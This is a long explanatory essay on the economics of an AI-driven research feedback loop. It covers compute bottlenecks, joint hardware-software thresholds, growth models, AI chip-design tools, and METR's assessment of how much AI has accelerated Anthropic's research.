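When research compute was measured in operations, the estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. With compute measured instead as the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate was not statistically different from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

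The same history can be consistent with both answers. For example, suppose wages stay the same while compute gets ten times cheaper, the largest training run grows 100-fold, and laboratories buy 100 times as much research compute per employee.

- Counted in operations, the price fell tenfold and the quantity rose 100-fold. Laboratories responded strongly to the lower price, and σ is 2.
- Counted in near-frontier experiments, each one needs 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much as before. Laboratories still run the same number per employee. They didn't cut back at all despite the higher price, and σ is 0.

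The disagreement is over whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the version of the calculation that counts operations. But if that version were right, adding the size of the largest training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, and the answer changed completely.

The available data can't show whether software progress needs more computing power. Laboratories don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies that research compute was nine times the compute of the final training runs. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but any change over the decade would distort them. The version with near-frontier experiments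 is the most affected, because a constant ratio means that the number of such experiments a laboratory can run never changes. The finding that laboratories kept that number steady is therefore partly a result of the assumption.

The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. Using only the years from 2020 lowers it to 1.49, with a standard error of about 0.65. Calculating compute prices differently gives 0.89, which would make the inputs complements. Whitfill and Wu say their checks all give similar results, but the loop has a speed limit if σ is 0.89 and none if it is 2.58. The data contain only 27 yearly observations. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

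### Davidson's case against a hard bottleneck

Davidson accepts that compute could become a bottleneck but expects this to happen late. His most direct argument in the Forethought note is that researchers need experiments, not compute as such, and each experiment takes less compute as algorithms improve. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many tests on models of a given capability. Because both inputs then double together, the threshold no longer depends on ρ, and progress accelerates whenever r is above 1.

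This holds only if tests on models of a fixed capability stay useful. A sceptic will answer that the important tests are those near the frontier, such as ones that use 1% of a laboratory's compute. A laboratory can run only a hundred of those at a time. Better algorithms make each test more informative about advanced models, but they don't increase the number it can run.

Davidson replies that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the past ten years, even though the number of near-frontier experiments that the world could run fell sharply. The number fell because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If training runs grow 4.5-fold a year and the chip stock 3.3-fold, the number of possible experiments falls by 27% a year, or about 22-fold in a decade.

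The argument is good but has two gaps. First, the total number of near-frontier tests worldwide can fall while the leading laboratories run as many as before, if they own a growing share of the chips. Second, and more seriously, the argument assumes that measured progress reflects how quickly researchers find new ideas. If much of that progress came from the Transformer becoming more valuable as training runs grew, the figures could have stayed high even while researchers were finding fewer new ideas. The lack of a visible slowdown is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

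He also doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. They usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while a software explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. Smarter researchers can choose better experiments and stop the hopeless ones early, so they get more out of the same chips.

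Estimates of ρ also tend to be closer to zero over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that companies need time to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks. In his view, they could switch to whatever research needs the least compute, such as improving the software around a model, and one way around the bottleneck would be enough. That is fair if such research can produce large enough gains, but if it stops at a tenfold gain, for example, the laboratory will have to wait for experiments again.

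Finally, he finds the speed limits themselves hard to believe, since a limit below 10 would mean that even an unlimited supply of perfect researchers couldn't make AI software progress ten times as fast. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. Estimates from the five AI researchers surveyed for Forethought's simulation imply a similar range. If 30 times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast count as 900 times the labour, their 10-fold speed-up implies a ρ of about −0.2, and their 28-fold speed-up implies almost exactly 0. But these are guesses by a handful of people about a situation that nobody has experienced.

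Davidson says the exact value within that range makes little difference until labour has grown by several factors of ten. The table casts some doubt on this. At 1,000 times today's labour, the pace is 10 at ρ = −0.2 and 32 at ρ = 0. Ten years of progress would take a year at the first pace and about four months at the second.

He puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. An explosion here means that effective compute for training grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

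### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill argue that we won't learn much more from statistical analysis of past data. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many useful ideas they find. They also want someone to test how often algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, a laboratory can rely on experiments that use little computing power.

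Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute each team gets, perhaps using AI labour to save money. More cheaply, laboratories could ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling the labour is probably too small a change to learn much from. With equal weights, it raises the pace by 41% at ρ = 0 and by 33% at ρ = −1. A manager can't tell these apart by guessing, although adding labour can raise the pace without limit at ρ = 0 and only up to twice its starting level at ρ = −1. Ten times the labour would raise the pace 3.2-fold at ρ = 0 and 1.8-fold at ρ = −1, a difference that a well-run trial might be able to detect.

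Such a trial would also have to separate a shortage of compute from a shortage of ideas. In 2026 METR measured how much AI agents could speed up NanoGPT training on a given budget, which covered both the AI and its experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but that progress levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors paid roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and their returns diminished much less. The agents could still buy more experiments when they stalled, so a lack of compute did not cause the stall in this case.

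The hardest claim to test is that ideas from small runs still work at frontier scale. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing it takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organizations have.

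## Joining the hardware and software loops

A software-only loop runs short of computing power for experiments because its stock of chips never grows. If AI also improves the chips, laboratories can run more experiments and more AI researchers, so a software loop that would otherwise fade might keep going.

### The joint threshold

In the simplest joint model, the number of AIs doing research is proportional to algorithmic efficiency multiplied by chip performance, so doubling either one doubles the AI workforce. AI does a share f of the research in each field, and people do the rest. If f is 0.05 in one field, a 1% larger AI workforce raises that field's research input by 0.05%.

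By the rule for partial automation, a 1% larger workforce eventually improves each technology by f·r per cent, using that field's own f and r. Both gains enlarge the AI workforce, so they add up, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the workforce ends up growing by more than another 1%:

f·r for software + f·r for hardware > 1

Suppose AI does all software research, where r is 0.8. The total is 0.8, so the software loop fades. Now suppose AI also does 5% of chip research, where r is 5. That adds 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, for a total of 1.05, and progress accelerates. The chip loop alone, at 0.25, is much weaker than the software loop.

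AI needs to do only a small share of chip research because the software loop multiplies the effect of every improvement in chips. When chip performance doubles, the AI workforce doubles, which leads to 0.8 doublings of software. Those lead to another 0.64, then 0.51, and so on, for a total of four. One doubling of chip performance therefore leads to five doublings of the AI workforce, one from the chips and four from software. If AI does 5% of chip research, these lead to 5 × 0.05 × 5 = 1.25 further doublings of chip performance. The break-even share is 4%, compared with 20% without the software loop.

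Just above the threshold, though, the acceleration is extremely slow. The next table uses the Jones equation with λ = 1 in both fields. It starts when software is doubling once a year and assumes that the two growth rates rise in step.

| Share of chip research done by AI | Total of f·r | Time until the equation reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.00 | never |
| 5% | 1.05 | 133 years |
| 10% | 1.30 | 21 years |
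| 20% | 1.80 | 7 years |

If λ were 0.5 in both fields, all these times would double.

The example also assumes that nothing limits what extra AI researchers can do, that improvements take effect immediately, and that laboratories replace all their old chips at once. If a laboratory replaced a quarter of its chips each year, a new chip with twice the performance would raise its capacity by 25% in the first year, not 100%.

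### Better chips also mean more experiments

A shortage of experiments slows the joint loop much less than the software loop. Suppose r for software is 1.2, and AI labour and experiment compute count equally. On a fixed stock of chips, only the labour half can grow, so the total is 0.6 and progress fades. By the simple formula, AI would have to do 8% of chip research to raise the total to 1. Better chips also allow more experiments, and including this effect lowers the requirement to 5%.

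A hard compute bottleneck would rule out a software-only runaway but not a joint one. If extra AI researchers add nothing to software without extra experiments, software can improve only as fast as chips allow. Even then, the joint loop passes the threshold once AI does about 9% of chip research.

The weak point of this argument is that chip research has bottlenecks too. Engineers have to build and test new transistors and manufacturing processes, and better software doesn't shorten the time a factory takes to make a test wafer.

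### A network of research fields

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out the general case in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper. They treat the economy as a network in which progress in one field can speed up research in the others. In their model, AI can take over tasks in software research, chip research, research on all other technology, and the production of goods and services.

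Each technology grows at its own pace, so they test the whole network with a table of elasticities. For the 5% example above, with λ = 1, the table is:

| A 1% rise in | changes yearly software improvement by | changes yearly chip improvement by |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.75% | 0.05% |
| Chip performance | 1% | 0.85% |

Suppose efficiency rises by 1% and chip performance by 0.28%. Yearly software improvement then rises by 0.75% + 0.28%, or 1.03%, and yearly chip improvement rises by 0.05% + 0.24%, or 0.29%. Each is about 1.03 times the initial rise in the same technology. This common factor is called the dominant eigenvalue of the table. If it is above 1, growth accelerates, as it did for a single technology with a total elasticity above 1.

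Software's effect on itself is 0.75 and chips' effect on themselves is 0.85, so neither would run away alone. Moravec's point that two sources of computing power can run away together still holds, even though ideas get harder to find in both fields.

### The loop through revenue

More capable models also bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next models more capable. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the same equations can describe a whole economy or a single company, and that this feedback loop is evidently already operating at the company level.

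They divide the total into three parts. In an example with invented numbers, the loop from algorithms to capabilities and back contributes 0.6. A 1% gain in capability also brings in 0.3% more revenue, which buys 0.3% more training compute and data and makes models 0.3% more capable. That contributes 0.3 without any research. The revenue also buys more experiments and AI researchers, and the resulting improvements to algorithms might contribute 0.24. Revenue therefore raises the total from 0.6 to 1.14, which turns a fading loop into an accelerating one.

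Revenue is also easy to overcount. A laboratory that takes customers from a rival strengthens its own loop but not the industry's. If every laboratory tries to buy more chips at once, chip prices rise and the same revenue buys fewer of them. Investors also pay for chips long before AI earns the money back, so growth that depends on their optimism can be mistaken for growth funded by AI revenue.

The definition of an outside input also changes. Chips bought with AI revenue count as outside help in a test of the software loop, but as part of the loop in a test of the whole network. Progress that depends on those purchases can therefore look self-sustaining only in the whole-network test. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calculation, mainly for simplicity and because they expect the larger ones to be slower.

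### From 13% of tasks to six years

An earlier version of the NBER paper's model shows how the parts add up. In Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, the condition for explosive growth, with rounded numbers, is

0.5 × general research + 1 × production + 1 × software research + 5 × chip research > 1

Each name stands for the share of tasks that AI does in that field. The weight for general research is low because r for the economy's overall technology is only about 0.32. The software weight of 1 is a compromise between 0.825, from Stockfish, and about 1.3, from other software. For simplicity, the formula assumes that old machines and chips wear out completely in each period.

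The weights add up to 7.5, so if AI did the same share of tasks everywhere, explosive growth would need 1/7.5, or about 13%. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, their summary of the 2026 paper for general readers, give the same 13%. But they also say that automating a task in chip research has about *ten* times the effect of automating one in production, while the 2025 weights make it five times. The agreement on 13% therefore doesn't mean that the two versions use the same numbers. (Anton Korinek, one of the four researchers, now works at the Anthropic Institute, but he did this research at the University of Virginia.)

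They find that automating 8% of tasks would already double the economy's long-run growth rate, so growth speeds up even before the loops reach the threshold. Loops below the threshold still amplify growth from outside, such as a growing number of researchers. If the loops add up to 0.5, the AI workforce grows twice as fast as it would from outside growth alone. At 0.8, it grows five times as fast, and at 0.95, twenty times. A laboratory that keeps adding chips could see dramatic growth without crossing the threshold, but the growth would fade if it stopped adding them.

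In their simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, output reaches infinity within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other field. On the rounded 2025 weights, this case totals 1.325, well above the 1.05 of the illustration. The simulated economy can also spend its growing output on more chips. Growth could become extraordinary within a few years, though the infinity is again not a forecast.

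Slower automation or lower returns raise the requirement for the other fields. The table uses the 2025 weights, replacing the software weight with the value of r shown.

| Software research done by AI | r for software | r for chips | Share of tasks AI must do in every other field |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.3 | 5 | none |
| All | 0.825 | 5 | 2.7% |
| 90% | 0.825 | 5 | 4.0% |
| Half | 0.825 | 5 | 9.0% |
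| All | 0.44 | 5 | 8.6% |
| All | 0.825 | 1 | 7.0% |

The row with an r of 0.44 for software accounts for algorithms that help only in large training runs. The last row shows what happens if r for chips falls to 1 as they approach physical limits. None of these changes pushes the requirement above 10%, so the conclusion is quite robust within the model. The timing is less robust. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues warn that growth may take many decades to explode if the loops are only just strong enough to pass the threshold.

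### Why the last tenth of the work matters most

All these results assume that a growing AI workforce keeps adding to research even if it can do only 5% of the tasks, but in practice the other 95% may soon become a bottleneck.

Computer engineers know this problem as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who described it in 1967. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

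1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI does 90 days' worth of the work instantly. The rest still takes ten days, so the project goes ten times as fast. Further improvement in the part AI does can't make the project faster.

With f at 0.9, making the AI workforce a thousand times as large raises research input about 500-fold (1,000^0.9) under the joint formula, but speeds up the project less than tenfold under Amdahl's law.

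The difference matters even more for the 5% of chip research that pushed the earlier example over the threshold. By the formula, a millionfold increase in the AI workforce would double the research input for chips (1,000,000^0.05 ≈ 2). Under Amdahl's law, doing 5% of the work instantly saves only 5% of the time, after which extra AI researchers add nothing. The contribution of 0.25 would shrink towards zero, and the joint loop would fade.

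The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that bottlenecks of this kind restrain growth. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues cite them and agree that such bottlenecks matter, but show that explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. For the chip example, the required pace is fairly modest. To match the formula, AI would have to do 11% of chip research by the time its workforce has grown tenfold, 29% after a thousandfold increase and half after a millionfold increase. Whether AI would keep up that pace depends on which tasks are left, since running another simulation is easier to automate than finding out why a new material fails in the factory.

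Amdahl's law also implies that the last steps of automation bring the largest gains. Going from no automation to 50% doubles the speed of research, and so does going from 90% to 95%. At 99%, research is a hundred times as fast as with no automation. If AI takes over the work at a steady rate, progress could look disappointing for years and then speed up sharply as the last human tasks are automated. A modest speed-up at 80% or 90% automation is therefore weak evidence about what would happen at 100%.

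But the law assumes that the work stays the same. If simulations become almost free, engineers can run thousands more of them and build fewer prototypes, which removes some of the slow work. This is again the question of whether inputs are substitutes or complements, applied to tasks instead of labour and compute.

### What AI has done in chip design

The share of chip research that AI does now is the hardest number in the joint condition to estimate. Google has used its AI system AlphaChip to arrange circuit blocks on several generations of its TPU chips. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the system has handled more of the layout with each generation and used shorter wires than Google's engineers did. AI has therefore been improving the hardware it runs on for years, so the loop exists, though it may be weak.

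A newer system, AlphaEvolve, writes and tests many versions of a program or design and keeps the best. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in May that engineers had put one of its circuit designs into the next generation of TPUs and now regularly used the system in TPU design. It also helped find better rules for deciding which data to keep in a fast memory store, in two days rather than the months that earlier work by people had taken. An improvement in code can take effect as soon as engineers install it, without waiting for new chips to be made, so this part of the hardware loop can run as fast as the software loop.

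In 2026, AI agents also began to design whole processors. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent that turned a 219-word specification into a complete processor layout, ready to send to a factory, in 12 hours without human help. The team estimates that the processor would perform about as well as a low-end Intel laptop chip from 2011. That is far below an H100, but the agent handled the whole process from specification to layout, while AlphaChip handles one step.

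The first version of the agent reasoned poorly about the overall design and signal timing, and needed very precise instructions. Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) described an improved version that took 80 hours to design an accelerator for running AI models. Both reports come from the company that makes the agent.

Commercial chip-design tools are also gaining AI agents. At the Computex trade fair in June 2026, Cadence, which sells chip-design software, presented an agent that checks whether a circuit does what its designers intended. Express Computer's *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design, powered by NVIDIA* (2026) reports the company's claim that the agent cuts a typical five-week checking cycle to less than a day. Downing's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (2026) reports that Synopsys, a competitor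 of Cadence, plans to make its own agent platform generally available by the end of 2026.

Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) warns that all the claims of speed gains come from the sellers or their customers, who measure different things against different baselines. Cadence calls its agent fully autonomous, but a Cadence manager told Tom's Hardware that this applied to one limited area. Synopsys said human engineers would always need to be involved.

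Even if the claims are accurate, Amdahl's law limits how much speeding up one step can speed up a whole chip project. Suppose a design takes 18 months, half of it spent on checking, and AI makes the checking 40 times as fast. The design then takes just over nine months. Including three months in the factory, the whole project takes about 12 months instead of 21, which is 1.7 times as fast.

Some projects have reportedly become about that much faster. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese article written from an investor's perspective, puts the usual design cycle at 18 to 24 months and says OpenAI and Broadcom had a chip ready for manufacturing in about nine. But a large budget, an experienced partner or a simpler design can also shorten a project, so the schedule alone doesn't show how much AI contributed.

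These examples all concern chip *design*, while the r of 5 for hardware also reflects research on manufacturing processes and equipment. If design makes up a third of hardware research and AI does 15% of design work, then AI does 5% of hardware research. That share seems possible in 2026, but companies' advertised speed gains can't confirm it. AI labour also counts towards f only if it keeps adding to chip research as the AI workforce grows. A tool that saves each project two months but stops improving creates no feedback, because it speeds up research only once.

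### Three loops at different speeds

The two-loop model leaves out AI and robots building more chips. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) treat this as a third loop and compare all three. They stress that their numbers are very rough.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 12 factors of ten |
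| Chip technology | Months to update factories, and many more to make the new chips | 65% | 6 factors of ten |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 5 factors of ten |

They think the slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate, because twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and new robots. Robots can keep copying what already exists as long as they have the materials and energy, whereas research has to keep finding new ideas. Their estimated chance of acceleration rises to 75% for software and chip technology together and to 90% for all three loops. These estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. Only two of the six orders of magnitude of improvement in chip technology are possible within the CMOS limit.

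They expect AI to automate software research first, because it needs no physical work and AI laboratories can collect training data from their own staff. They think chip research will be harder to automate because chip researchers work at other companies, often pass on their skills from person to person, and have to test many ideas in the physical world. Production would come last because it needs capable robots all along the supply chain.

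Hardware and software improve with different delays, so progress could come in waves. Suppose AI does all software research, with r at 0.8 and λ at 1, and the first doubling of efficiency takes three months. Each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, so four doublings take 16 months, and by then the pace has halved. If the laboratory then replaced all its chips with ones twice as good, software progress would return to its original pace. If the new chips took four years to arrive, software would have doubled eight times by then, and a doubling would take about a year. Someone who looked only at the years before the new chips arrived would see progress slowing and conclude that the loop had failed.

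*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a similar "bumpy" scenario, in which software improves about a thousandfold and then stalls, and better hardware later starts a slower acceleration. In its "gradual" scenario, nothing accelerates until AI and robots run the whole supply chain. In its "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI then shortens the delays in making chips.

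The rapid scenario is the most speculative because it assumes that greater intelligence can speed up construction and chemistry about as well as it speeds up programming. The paper notes that fruit flies can double in number within days, which shows that physical things containing something like a computer can multiply that fast, though it acknowledges that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software as a chip can. The example shows that rapid copying is physically possible, but it provides little evidence about how soon a factory that now takes years to build could be built in weeks.

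### Late software and abundant hardware

The two loops also don't have to start at the same time. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) considers what would happen if hardware kept improving for decades before anyone wrote the software for human-level AI.

Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarizes the argument that the outcome depends on whether hardware or software is the harder problem. If software is easy, researchers will build human-level AI as soon as they can afford a computer that can run it. They will have little computing power left for more copies, so the intelligence explosion can at first go only as fast as hardware improves. If software is hard, computers will be far more powerful than necessary by the time somebody solves it. The first human-level AI could then run as many copies at once, or run very fast, from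 the start.

Suppose the first computer able to run such an AI costs $1 billion, and the price of computing halves every two years. If the software is ready that year, $1 billion buys enough computing to run one AI researcher, but if it is ready twenty years later, the same money buys enough for about a thousand. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue for an explosion that is both late and smooth. People who expect the software to be difficult should therefore expect to wait longer for an explosion but have less warning of it.

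Sandberg attributed the difficulty of software to *serial* bottlenecks. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and he doubted that 10,000 researchers could do in one year what 1,000 could do in ten. If these bottlenecks remain after AI arrives, a thousand AI researchers will face them too. Plentiful hardware would then help mainly by making each researcher think faster, but chips are much better at running more researchers in parallel than at speeding each one up. Serial bottlenecks are therefore a reason to expect a late start, but they would also weaken the explosion that follows.

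Modern AI changes the other half of the argument, because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy. By the six-operations rule, training on one token takes as much calculation as generating about three. The chips that train a model on 15 trillion tokens over three months could therefore generate up to 45 trillion tokens in the next three months. At 50 tokens a second each, that is more than 100,000 copies running continuously. The real number would be lower, because memory slows down generation more than training, but still far more than one.

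The first AI able to do all software research would probably start with many copies, even if it arrived early. This makes a large initial speed-up more likely than Shulman and Sandberg's early case suggests. Starting with many copies doesn't change r or f, so whether progress keeps accelerating afterwards still depends on the joint threshold.

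## Comparing the threshold with what laboratories report

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues applied numerical estimates to the threshold for the software loop and concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain its own acceleration, though it seemed to be getting stronger. In November, METR published an outside assessment of how much faster progress had become at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR measured a change in pace, while the threshold depends on how much each better model adds to research, so the two results can't be compared directly. They also aren't fully independent, because Tom Cunningham works at METR.

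### Fifteen per cent per point

The loop runs from research to algorithms to capability and back to research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the strengths of these three links multiply to more than 1.

For the link from research to algorithms they use an r of 1. For the link from algorithms to capability they use the ECI. Across models, the index rises by 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), which is 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds just as much. That leaves x, the percentage by which one more ECI point raises research input. They found almost no evidence on x, so they worked out how large it would have to be:

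1 × 6.5 × x > 1, so x > 0.154, or about 15%

Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points. If each point raises research input by 15.4%, compounded continuously, those 4.5 points also double the input. At r = 1, that is just enough to keep the doublings in efficiency from slowing down.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. On this calibration, Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

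Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual value from two years of progress. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies disagreed about whether AI made engineers more productive at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. That makes the product 0.56, a little over half the threshold.

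The verdict depends on r, and the published growth rates allow values from about 0.6 to 2.

| r | Gain per point needed | Total gain needed over 16 points | Loop strength if research became 4 times as productive | Loop strength if it became twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 26% | 60-fold | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 15% | 12-fold | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 7.7% | 3.4-fold | 1.13 | 0.56 |

At r = 2, the staff's estimate would already put Anthropic above the threshold, since the break-even value of r is about 1.8. The 6.5 figure matters as much as r. If many algorithms help only in large training runs, better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips might add half as many points, and the required gain at r = 1 would rise to 31%.

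An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose research productivity reached 1.3 times its starting level after ten points and 4 times after all 16. The average gain is still 9% per point, but each of the last six points added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

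Two other considerations lower the estimate. The fourfold figure describes people's work, but research also needs compute for experiments. If labour makes up a third of research spending, making it four times as productive raises total research input only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. The calculation also combines one model's score with a staff survey about another, Claude Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview scored 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of 16, the estimate would fall from 9% to 7% per point.

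A second way to estimate x uses the share of a laboratory's research budget that goes to running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that one more ECI point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers, a range they derive from older studies and don't consider reliable. Multiplying that range by the budget share gives x. For x to reach 9% per point, Anthropic would have to spend between 29% and 58% of its research budget on running AI. For x to reach 15%, it would have to spend at least half. No laboratory publishes this share. If Anthropic's is closer to a tenth, the fourfold figure is probably much too high.

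### What staff say about their own speed

The calibration leans on the fourfold figure, and few people outside Anthropic accept it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* spells out what it would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would be just as well off if it gave up AI entirely and its technical staff instead did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post calls this very unlikely. (Redwood Research is an AI safety organization.)

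People can easily report a fourfold gain in good faith when the real gain is much smaller. An engineer who finishes a coding task in two hours instead of eight is four times as fast on that task. If such tasks take up half the working week, the whole week's work goes only 1.6 times as fast. The engineer may also use AI for jobs that weren't worth doing before, such as an extra chart, and count the time they would have taken by hand as time saved.

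In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey and found that the survey provided little evidence. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and METR's previous research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. In METR's own survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, respondents reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold.

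In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Thomas Kwa of METR thinks the figure is still very informative. Kwa (2026) assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and finds that a researcher's total output then more than doubles in every standard economic model he tried. As an illustration, suppose output depends on code and other work, with code having a third of the weight. Eight times the code then gives 8^(1/3), or twice, the output. If code has half the weight, output rises 2.8 times.

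The assumption about quality is the weak point. If half of the new code is padding, useful code has increased fourfold, which at a weight of one third gives only 1.6 times the output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

### Tests of AI on research work

Laboratories also test their models on pieces of AI research. In one recurring test, Anthropic has each new model try to make training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%.

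The test that produced a 52-fold speed-up on a fixed piece of code shows that AI is rapidly getting better at a kind of work that is easy to check by timing the result. The speed-up doesn't make training at Anthropic 52 times cheaper, because the company's engineers have already removed much of the waste from the code it uses for training.

Judgement is harder to test. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude and human researchers each chose the next step in an AI research project. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. They also cite company reports that models outperformed people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but usually failed at complex debugging.

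With such uneven skills, AI would speed up only part of the work. METR's NanoGPT experiment also suggests this, since AI agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Anyone can repeat that experiment, but Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has audited the figures Anthropic reports about itself, which the company published days after filing to go public.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports OpenAI's best-known claim, that it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. This is a target, so it doesn't show how strong the loop is now.

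### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

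METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers well-specified tasks, meaning those that a program or a language model can grade. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. To explain this drop, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

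METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. AI therefore made overall progress about 1.6 times as fast.

The gain in algorithmic research must have been larger than that, because part of the progress comes from bigger training runs, which AI researchers don't directly speed up. Suppose the old pace was 1, with compute and algorithms each contributing 0.5. If compute still contributes 0.5, algorithms now contribute 1.4. Without AI, algorithms would have contributed about 0.7, so AI roughly doubled the pace of algorithmic progress.

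People still direct this work. METR found that research advanced mainly through AI assistance, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system, staff using the best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. If all of Anthropic's research had become 12 times as fast, it would be hard to explain why benchmark scores were growing only twice as fast.

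The result surprised some close observers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz takes the findings to suggest that fully automated self-improvement could be less than a year away. He calls this a naive extrapolation. It also assumes that a speed-up will lead to a runaway, which depends on how strong the feedback loop is.

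### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on missing evidence. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

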